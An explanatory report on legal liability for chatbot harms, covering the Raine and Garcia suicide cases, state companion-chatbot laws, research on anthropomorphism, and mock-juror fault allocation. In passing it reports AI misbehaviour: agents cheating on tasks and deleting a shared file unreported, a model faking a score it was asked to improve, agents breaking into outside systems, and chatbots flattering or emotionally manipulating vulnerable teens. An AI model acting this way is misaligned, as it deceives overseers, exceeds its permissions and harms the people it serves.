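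It is also unclear whom a company must warn. California therapists have a duty to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens, but Law360 reported that OpenAI denies it had any duty to warn in the Florida State University case.

Retraining changes the model's tendencies, so it can affect replies that no filter would catch, such as warm agreement with a hopeless remark. Of the six designs, it comes closest to addressing the families' complaints. But retraining is slow, and its results are hard to predict. A model trained to be careful about suicide may lecture people who make dark jokes. In October 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to protect users' mental health, and that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. The Raines' lawyers deny that it was ever restrictive. Developers would also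 have to test the new model in long conversations, since GPT-4o had performed perfectly on single prompts.

### Whether OpenAI could have prevented it

The Raines' lawyers argue that GPT-4o was defective under both of California's tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, they claim that a reasonable consumer would not expect safety features to "degrade" in normal use. A juror's belief that chatbots follow rules would help the family. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as ordinary software will expect its safeguards to stay reliable with continued use, just as they expect a smoke alarm to stay sensitive as a room fills with smoke. An engineer might know that the safeguards can weaken, but the test concerns ordinary users.

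The risk-benefit test also favours the family in one respect, because if they show that the design was a cause of Adam's death, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors can consider how practical a safer design would have been, how much it would have cost, and what help some users would have lost.

A programmer could have written code in the software around the model to act on repeated flags. Many people would say OpenAI could have controlled the model itself by typing in a rule too, but OpenAI had already written that ChatGPT must not encourage self-harm, and this did not stop it from doing so.

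The family's lawyers answer that OpenAI managed to block requests for copyrighted material, an argument that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) also reports. The law firm Tyson & Mendes, commenting on the case, likewise says OpenAI "programmed" ChatGPT to refuse certain requests. The strength of the comparison depends on how those refusals work. If separate software blocks the requests, OpenAI could probably have used something similar for self-harm. If the model has merely learned to refuse them, the comparison is much weaker, because learned refusals fail too. The New York Times has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reproduced its articles almost word for word.

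Developers have some control over a learned model, even though nobody can predict every reply. OpenAI chose the training examples, the rewards, the tests and the release date. Similarly, a brewer decides how strong the beer will be but can't direct a single yeast cell. People who know more about the technology may overlook this control and go to the other extreme, saying that nobody controls a learned model.

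Recent tests also show how much learned behaviour varies between products. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Rates also differed widely among Google's own models, with the newer Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheating in 8.0 and 18.6 percent of runs.

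The developers' choices probably contributed to such large differences, although the test doesn't show which choices mattered, and the models also differ in ability. The test also doesn't measure harm to users. An agent that never deletes the wrong file might still flatter a suicidal teenager, and Gray Swan has a separate test for sycophancy. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes situations. That may be right, but someone would have to test it in those situations. The models are also much newer than the GPT-4o that Adam used, so their scores can't show what OpenAI could do in early 2025.

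The family has a stronger argument about testing. OpenAI built ChatGPT for long conversations but, if the family's lawyers are right, tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on single prompts. Testing over several turns needed no new technology. The argument works whether or not jurors think ChatGPT follows rules, because it concerns what OpenAI's staff did before they released the model.

The family would still have to prove that better testing would have led to a change that affected what happened to Adam. OpenAI will point out that ChatGPT directed him to seek help at least 100 times, which suggests that its training often worked. His parents can reply that each time, ChatGPT had responded to signs of danger, and that the software around it let the conversation continue.

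## Lack of feeling and the demand for less human-like chatbots

Someone who calls a chatbot cold may mean that it feels nothing, that emotion plays no part in how it works, or that its words leave people unmoved. Each can be true without the others. A recording of a sad song feels nothing, but it can make a listener cry. Call-centre software that labels callers as angry represents emotion without feeling it, and the callers may never notice. At least one language model has internal patterns that represent emotions and affect its output, but this doesn't show that it feels them.

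Lawsuits over emotional harm mostly depend on how a chatbot's words affect people. A court can decide that a company was careless to release an app that drew a boy away from his family without deciding whether the app had an inner life. What happens inside the software matters only indirectly. For example, if a company told users that its chatbot loved them, the users could call that claim deceptive because the chatbot couldn't love anyone.

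### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The account of his life in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) comes from her complaint, and Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume it was true at that stage of the case.

Sewell chatted with teacher and therapist characters, but mostly with characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. The Daenerys character asked him to stay faithful to her and ignore other women's romantic interest. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he could come home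 to her right now. The character urged him to, and he died by suicide soon afterwards.

Those last messages don't mention death, so a filter for suicidal language would probably have missed them.

Garcia also complained about how human the characters seemed. They stuttered to convey nervousness and wrote "Uhm". An ellipsis appeared while users waited for a reply, as if someone were typing. When users asked, many characters insisted they were real people.

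According to the complaint, Sewell was too young to understand that Daenerys was not real. He wrote in his journal that he and the character both got depressed when they were apart. This suggests he thought the character had feelings, but he could have thought so without believing that a human was typing the replies.

### "Words strung together by an LLM"

The company argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. It relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, so it didn't have to establish who was speaking. Conway let the company invoke that right in May 2025. The company also compared its characters to those in video games, which courts do protect, but she said it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

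Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett contrasted two ways of moderating a website. If a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out the company's own choice about what to express. But if the company asks an AI to remove whatever is "hateful" and the AI decides what that means, perhaps no human has made such a choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

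Her phrase resembles the description of chatbots as mindless text predictors. People use that description to play down what a chatbot can do to anyone, but here it helped the family by weakening the free-speech defence. Garcia could argue, without contradicting herself, that nobody was expressing anything through the Daenerys character and that its words still had a powerful effect on her son.

The law professor Eric Goldman strongly disagrees with the ruling. His blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) argues that strings of words are speech by definition, and that a court could only sensibly ask who the speaker is. The free-speech group FIRE also thinks the ruling was a mistake, and argued in a brief that higher courts should address it soon. A company could say that it speaks through its chatbot because it chose the training and the rewards, but it would then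 find it harder to disown what the chatbot wrote. Goldman suggests that the company relied on its users' rights partly to avoid calling itself the publisher, since doing so could hurt it in other cases, such as defamation suits.

Some of the ruling's supporters also overstate it. Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the suit, takes the ruling to mean that the output is not protected speech because it lacks the human intention that expression requires. Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage".

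On product liability, she distinguished defects in the app from the ideas its characters expressed. She counted the human mannerisms among the alleged defects, along with missing age checks and the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content. She reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects.

Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That seems wrong about age checks, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. The objection is much stronger against the claim about mannerisms, because a character's stutter is both a design feature and part of what the character expresses. Goldman also argues that the First Amendment forbids compulsory age checks online. That argument became somewhat weaker a month later, when the Supreme Court upheld a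 Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites.

Conway did not have to decide whether the Daenerys character felt anything. For negligence, it was enough at this stage that the defendants had allegedly released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control. The evidence that they knew of the risk included a concern Google's staff had raised in 2021 that users of an earlier chatbot by the same engineers might "ascribe too much meaning to the text".

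Sewell's beliefs mattered most to the claim of deceptive trade practices, because Garcia had to show that the deception had harmed him. Her allegation that he thought the characters were real was enough for now, but she had not alleged that he believed the therapist character had a licence.

Conway rejected only the claim explicitly about emotional harm, intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for it and the company had not directed its conduct at Garcia herself. The claims about a badly designed product went ahead.

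The ruling did not decide whether the design was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, what he had believed, or whether a better-argued speech defence would succeed. No jury answered these questions, because Garcia settled in January 2026 with the company, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contain no admission of liability.

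By then Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chat, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes. The suits may have contributed to this, but legislators were also pressuring the company.

### Companion-chatbot laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are "not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. The attorney general enforces the law and can seek injunctions and civil penalties, according to the chamber of commerce EACCNY.

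An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have required operators to tell users that the companion was a computer program "unable to feel human emotion". Operators would thus have told someone like Sewell that Daenerys did not miss him, which the enacted wording does not require. But companies would also have had to assert something about machine feelings that some researchers regard as an open question, while nobody disputes that a chatbot isn't human.

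California's law has applied since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so Ruth's pharmacy chatbot would probably be exempt. An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled
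- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service
- tell users it knows are minors that they are interacting with AI, and by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct
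- warn that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027

Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Existing claims such as negligence remain available.

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243*, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators dropped this requirement and limited the regular reminders to minors.

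Other states have since passed similar laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists eleven states that had enacted one by mid-2026 and groups them by how often they require reminders to users.

| Who must get reminders | States |
|---|---|
| All users, every three hours | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Minors only, every three hours | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
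| Adults every three hours, minors every hour | Connecticut, Washington |

Oregon's and Washington's laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026). *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes these two as a new generation of laws because they also regulate design and attempts to keep people engaged.

California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. The law amends the earlier one and adds a chapter on children's safety (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1119*, 2026). It would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, since legislators did not treat it as urgent. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The law also limits how long minors can chat and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot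 detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law. Operators must also assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it (Associated Press, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026).

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 that would have banned companion chatbots for minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. He feared that such broad restrictions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban", according to F3 Law's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* (2025). His concern was reasonable, because nobody can guarantee what a trained model will write.

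These laws reflect more than one idea of how chatbots harm people. Some duties make sense only if users forget or don't realise that they are talking to software, while others would be useful even if every user understood this.

| Duty | Does it assume that users mistake the chatbot for a person? |
|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | Yes |
| Ban on claims of being human or sentient | Partly, since a user may know it is software and still think it has feelings |
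| Referral to crisis services | No |
| Break reminders and time limits | No |
| Limits on emotional manipulation | No |
| Alerts to parents | No |

California's 2025 law explicitly assumes that the risk comes from mistaking a chatbot for a person, because it requires operators to notify adults only if a reasonable person would be misled. As people become more familiar with chatbots, fewer will be misled and the duty will apply less often, but people's emotional attachments to chatbots could become just as strong, or stronger.

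### People who know it is software

Many people become attached to chatbots even though they know they are talking to software. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* discusses a television interview with a man who used a companion chatbot while his wife was mentally ill. He had not heard a word of affection in longer than he could remember. He knew the companion was "just code running on a server", but its words still affected him.

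One man's account can't show how common it is to confide in a chatbot while knowing how it works, but some of ELIZA's users did so in the 1960s. Techdirt adds that some people turn to a chatbot because it isn't a person and so won't judge them or call the police.

This is a serious problem for any law that relies mainly on disclosure. The man in the interview knew what his companion was, so he would have learned nothing new from a notice every three hours. The notice might have helped Sewell if he thought Daenerys was a person, as his mother alleged. But if he knew she was software and thought the software loved him, he could have agreed with the notice and still believed that.

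Children may also find it harder than adults to keep in mind what they know about a chatbot, which is a reason both to remind them and to avoid depending on the reminders.

### Machines, tools and companions

Telling people that a chatbot is a machine may not change how much of a mind they think it has. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One explained how language models work as machines, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as potential companions with intentions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

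| Type of capacity | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings for thinking and emotion but not for bodily states such as tiredness. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. Even after the companion video, the average rating for emotional capacities was far below the middle of the scale.

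The machine and tool videos did not detectably lower the ratings compared with no video. One likely reason is that most people already thought language models had very little emotion, so the ratings had little room to fall. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human have the same limit, since most adults already know it isn't.

Participants who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 versus 4.31 out of 7). Someone who stops thinking of a chatbot as a friend may therefore start to see it as a reliable instrument, which could make bad medical advice more dangerous. People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models than those who watched no video, so describing the machinery doesn't necessarily make people like the models less.

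In a second experiment nine months later, 604 participants answered factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Theta contradicted itself in some of its answers, for example by stating that divers could visit a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there. Participants who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on these contradictory answers.

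This is good evidence that a short explanation can make people more careful about facts, but much weaker evidence about emotional harm, because Chen and colleagues did not study people who were lonely or in distress, and no participant spent weeks with a companion chatbot that remembered them. People's ratings of a chatbot's emotions also don't show how much its words affect them.

### Whether reminders help or harm

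There is little direct evidence on the reminders these laws require. Their timing is one reason to doubt they have much effect. A teenager who chats for 20 minutes at a time, several times a day, may never reach the three-hour mark. If Allan Brooks had spent his 14 hours a day on ChatGPT in one continuous session under New York's rule, he would have seen about five notices a day, none of which would have warned him about sycophancy.

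Techdirt argues that interruptions can do harm. Generic hotline messages can seem dismissive, and one user complained that the person on a crisis line felt more robotic than an actual robot. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi, prefers to keep characters in role even in a crisis, because users are more likely to accept help from a source they trust and may ignore it if the character suddenly changes.

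Most of this evidence concerns hotline messages, so it applies only loosely to a notice that the chatbot isn't human. California's SB 243 requires the operator to issue a notification but doesn't say that it has to be in the character's voice, so Techdirt may be wrong that laws like this one require chatbots to break character. A banner above the chat could state the facts and give a crisis number while the character continued to respond kindly. Some users would still resent or ignore the banner.

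A proper test would randomly assign companion-app users to get or not get reminders that the chatbot is software, and follow them for several months. It would have to measure how lonely they were and whether they sought help from other people. Most users probably know already that the chatbot is software, so asking whether they remembered it would be easier but less informative.

### How warm a chatbot should be

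One argument for warm chatbots is that many people have nobody else to talk to. Techdirt cites a study in which one in eight young people used chatbots for mental health support, and more than 90 percent of those users found it helpful. Thirty users of Replika, a companion app, reported that it had saved their lives. Suicide prevention also relies on validation and hope, which a chatbot can offer at any hour. On this view, making chatbots colder could leave some lonely people worse off.

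Satisfied users are weak evidence of safety, however, since people in the sycophancy experiments also preferred the flattering responses. Reports that a chatbot saved someone's life also come only from survivors. Courts, by contrast, see the people whom chatbots may have harmed and almost never those whom chatbots helped. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, similarly argues against strict liability for AI because he fears it would discourage companies from offering systems that do more good than harm. His argument is a reason to count the benefits, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the harms for a 14-year-old.

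The case against human-like design is strongest where the design misleads users or exploits their attachment. Alaap Shah, a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, thinks the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers may cover AI tools that do either. A chatbot character misleads users when it claims to be a real person. If it asks a boy to ignore other girls, it exploits his attachment, and would do so even if he knew it was a chatbot.

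A chatbot can be kind without either behaviour. It can respond gently to a user in distress and encourage them to call a friend, without claiming to miss the user or to suffer when the user leaves. It can also use a familiar manner to soften a correction, as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant often did when responding to delusional beliefs.

Companies could therefore remove the false claims and the appeals to loyalty while keeping a considerate tone. It is harder to decide what to do about features that comfort some people but trap others, such as companions that remember a user's life or play the role of a lover. Age limits address part of this, but they don't help an adult who knows that his companion is software and still can't bear to close the app.

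## Whether blame can rest on the machine

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). People who think software has no motives will consider only the companies when assigning blame, while those who think the agents acted for themselves may excuse the companies because nobody there chose to attack.

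Whether a machine has motives of its own doesn't settle who is to blame for the harm it causes. A dog has motives, but in California its owner has to pay if it bites a postman, even if the owner never told it to bite. When a boiler, which has no motives, causes harm, we still have to work out whether to blame the manufacturer, the fitter or the householder who ignored the smell of gas.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits. The term doesn't imply human-like motives or moral responsibility. It fits a self-driving taxi, which picks its own route to the passenger's chosen airport. It also fits Claude Opus 4.6, which faked the score that testers had asked it to improve. Anthropic chose the training that produced a model inclined to do this,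 though it didn't choose the method itself.

### Why tort law looks for a person or a company

Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, assigns fault only to legal persons, meaning human beings and organisations such as companies. California's basic negligence rule, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, makes "every person" responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money. If a jury could assign the chatbot 15 percent of the fault for Ruth's burst appendix, nobody would pay that share.

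Lawyers have two familiar ways to assign a machine's share of the blame to a company. One is to treat the AI like an employee, since employers are generally liable for harm their employees carelessly cause at work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two figures, and the total of 64 percent put the employer above the 60 percent threshold at which Pennsylvania can make one defendant liable for all the damages. If courts treated a chatbot like that employee, the company would be responsible for whatever share of the fault jurors attributed to the chatbot.

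The other way is to treat the AI as a product. In 1944 Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued, in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, that a manufacturer should pay for injuries from defective products even if it had not been careless. The manufacturer, he reasoned, could insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. The same reasoning applies to a company with millions of chatbot users, whether or not the chatbot has aims of its own.

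Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) review arguments from legal scholars who have considered punishing the AI itself in *Till I can get my satisfaction*. Gabriel Hallevy points out that the law already punishes corporations, which have no bodies to imprison, and suggests that deletion could serve as a death penalty and useful public work as community service. Christina Mulligan argues that victims can't simply choose to take satisfaction from the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. A family that blames the chatbot might feel little relief when a company pays compensation.

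The comparison with corporations has a serious weakness, because a fine takes money from a corporation's owners and gives its managers a reason to behave better, whereas deleting one copy of a model costs its maker almost nothing. Joanna Bryson and colleagues fear that companies would use an AI with legal personhood to absorb their own liability. Ungless and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for companies' attempts to distance themselves from outcomes they are responsible for, and give Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an example. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch accept that punishing an AI could express condemnation and discourage similar products, but they think the drawbacks are too great. They propose designating someone in advance to answer for the AI's crimes.

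People can evidently want to punish a machine while knowing that doing so makes little sense. In research by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, participants wanted to punish AI systems that had caused harm, but most were unwilling to give such systems the independence or assets that would make punishment possible. They also doubted that punishment would work as retribution or deterrence. In an older experiment, people gave up some of their own reward so that a computer that had cheated them would get less, though they later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

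### New laws in California, Colorado and Europe

California has banned one version of the defense that the machine is to blame. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the legislature passed as Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the ban narrow but targeted. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, referred to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

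Defendants who can't argue that "the chatbot did it by itself" can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the chatbot would write, but foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm. A pharmacy chain can know that its chatbot will sometimes miss an emergency without being able to predict the word "gastroenteritis". The ban therefore directs attention to what the company knew and did.

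California's law stops a company from putting the blame on its chatbot, but the practical effect may be small. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family blamed misuse and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and the law doesn't bar either argument. Defendants can also point to the comparative fault of other people or organisations, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws, so a company can still put some of the blame on the user.

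The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved in May 2026, sets out how to divide fault, though only for discrimination claims. It covers important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care when automated technology materially influenced them. If a landlord unlawfully rejects a tenant because of a score from another company's software, the court determines the relative fault of the landlord, who is the deployer, and the software's developer. The court assigns no share to the software, and the law gives the court no new power to assign one to the tenant.

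The developer is liable only if the landlord used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own part in the discrimination. Under the law, using automated technology is no defence for breaching an existing legal duty. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Most chatbot advice is exempt, because the law excludes technology that converses with consumers if nobody markets or intends it for the decisions the law covers and its terms of use forbid using it for them.

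The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by treating software, including AI systems, as a product whose makers are strictly liable for harm from its defects. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If Ruth's case arose in the EU and both the pharmacy chain and the model's developer were liable, she would not have to work out which of them had made the decisive mistake.

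| | California | Colorado | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims covered | Civil claims that AI caused harm | Discrimination in important decisions | Harm from defective products |
| Main effect | Bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Divides fault between developer and deployer | Lets the victim claim the full amount from any liable company |
| Can the victim's own fault reduce compensation? | Yes, under existing law | Only where existing law allows it | Yes |
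| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 9 December 2026 |

None of these laws lets a company avoid liability by blaming its software, but jurors may still feel less angry at a company because a machine made the decision.

### Discrimination without a bigot

People seem to react more mildly to discrimination by an algorithm than to discrimination by a person. The main evidence comes from eight studies that Bigman, Wilson and colleagues published in 2022 as *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its screener kept giving female applicants low ratings. Some participants read that the screener was a human recruiter, and others that it was a self-learning algorithm.

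In the first study, participants rated the algorithm's prejudice at 54 out of 100 and the recruiter's at 72. They rated the algorithm's objectivity at 51 and the recruiter's at 25, although both had treated women in exactly the same way. In the second study, outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the recruiter. A statistical analysis suggested that the difference in perceived prejudice accounted for the difference in outrage.

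The researchers added participants to the second study after the first 240 showed no clear difference in outrage. Adding participants after seeing the data can produce false positives, but the final difference was large enough to make that unlikely, and five further studies also found less outrage at algorithms.

If a recruiter rejects nearly every woman who applies to a company, an obvious explanation is that he dislikes women, and the company looks as if it trusted a bigot and perhaps shared his views. If an algorithm rejects them, the company may look as if it merely bought faulty equipment. The women lose the same jobs in both cases, and the company may have been just as careless in failing to check the results.

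The evidence about the company itself is mixed. In the third study, the researchers measured outrage at the company's hiring practices before and after participants learned of the discrimination.

| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Algorithm | Human recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 23.58 | 11.42 |
| After | 64.50 | 60.15 |
| Increase | 40.92 | 48.73 |

News of the discrimination raised outrage less when the company had used an algorithm than when it had used a recruiter. But participants disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, so the company that used one ended up facing no less outrage. In the fourth study, participants compared two such companies side by side and judged the one with the algorithm a little less harshly (54 against 60). In the eighth study, which came closest to a jury's task, participants were less likely to find the company legally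 liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had.

The importance of motive depends on the legal claim. Some American discrimination claims require proof that the employer meant to discriminate, so a lack of prejudice could matter a good deal. Others require only an unjustified difference in results. Negligence doesn't require malice, so a juror who was lenient toward a chatbot company because the chatbot meant no harm would be making a legal mistake.

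A plaintiff's lawyer could respond by shifting attention from the machine to the people who made it. In the sixth study, some participants learned that the algorithm came from a company known as a hostile place for women to work. They were about as outraged as participants who read about a human recruiter (5.83 and 5.85 on a 1-to-7 scale). When the algorithm came from a company that treated men and women equally, outrage fell to 4.96. Participants readily attributed the makers' motives to the machine, which suggests that internal emails about keeping users engaged might affect a jury more than any theory about ChatGPT's own motives.

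Describing the algorithm as human-like made it seem more prejudiced but did not change people's outrage, so something else about the description must have reduced outrage about as much as the perceived prejudice increased it.

The effect does not seem to come from ignorance either. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at the human and their outrage at the algorithm. They may have understood that an algorithm does not dislike women, but that is hardly a reason to criticize the company less.

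Later work that Bigman co-wrote contradicts the finding about motive. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022), a conference poster, reports four studies with 1,252 participants in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. So it would be unsafe to assume that every jury will see an algorithm as free of prejudice.

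People may also be more forgiving of AI when a decision goes against them personally. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, when it came from AI. If this happens outside experiments, some people with good claims may never sue.

### Automated drivers and robots

Studies of driving have produced conflicting results on whether people blame a machine more or less than a human. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. But Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations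 they tested.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the comparison. In the first study, people could also blame a human who had made a mistake. Ruth's case is similar because the chatbot gave a bad answer and she ignored her sister, so jurors might blame the chatbot less and her more. However, the human in a shared car has the job of watching the road and stepping in, while Ruth had turned to the chatbot because she didn't know what was wrong with her.

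*Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) notes that studies of robots conflict too. In one, people blamed a robot that seemed autonomous almost as much as they blamed a human, but blamed a robot that wasn't autonomous only about as much as the surrounding conditions. In another, people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed to have less agency, whether these were humans, computers or robots. So a company can't be sure that describing its chatbot as acting for itself will help it avoid blame.

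These studies measure how much blame people assign to the machine. The machine can't pay damages, so a court would have to decide how to treat that blame.

### What mock jurors did with the machine's share

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in an experiment they reported in November 2026. They used Prolific to recruit American adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Before starting, participants had to learn the three conditions for legally relevant fault: the party acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Ninety-four people gave up before finishing, so the final sample of 199 was probably more patient than a typical jury, as well as better educated.

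Each participant judged two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss. Every case had a victim, a user, and a deployer. The user had given the AI a task, and the deployer was the company that had built the AI and offered it to the public.

| Case | What happened | Answers that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them AI, and a scammer used a recording to trick her husband | 15.6% |
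| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor, and fasted on a friend's advice | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduced parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked the AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records | 37.1% |

In the first phase, participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second, the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third, participants learned some legal rules about compensation and made a final division while a calculator showed how much money each party would pay or receive.

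After the researchers excluded some answers from people who had misread the facts, 190 participants still had answers in both cases. Of these, 69 (36.3 percent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One participant put 65 percent on the AI in the data-loss case because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and excused the company because it had not been directly involved. Another gave the AI 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. The first participant saw the AI as a culprit in its own right, as a company might hope jurors would.

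### One case, three jurors

Three participants happened to give the same first answer in the manuscript case, putting 10 percent of the fault on the author, 40 percent on the deployer, 35 percent on the editor who had used the AI, and 15 percent on the AI. When the researchers removed the AI, the three reassigned its 15 percent in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | Most the victim can recover |
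|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Juror 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Juror 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The last column applies comparative fault to the $100,000 loss. Juror 1 moved the AI's whole share of the fault to the company that deployed it, so the change cost the author nothing.

Juror 2 kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions. These shares totaled 85 percent in the first phase, so dividing each by 0.85 brings the total back to 100. With the AI removed, the author's share rises from 10 percent to 11.8, the deployer's from 40 to 47.1 and the user's from 35 to 41.2.

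Juror 3 raised the author's share from 10 to 25 percent, far more than rescaling would explain, and lowered the deployer's from 40 to 30. The facts had not changed. The author would receive $15,000 less than under Juror 1's division, only because Juror 3 had learned that an AI can't be at fault.

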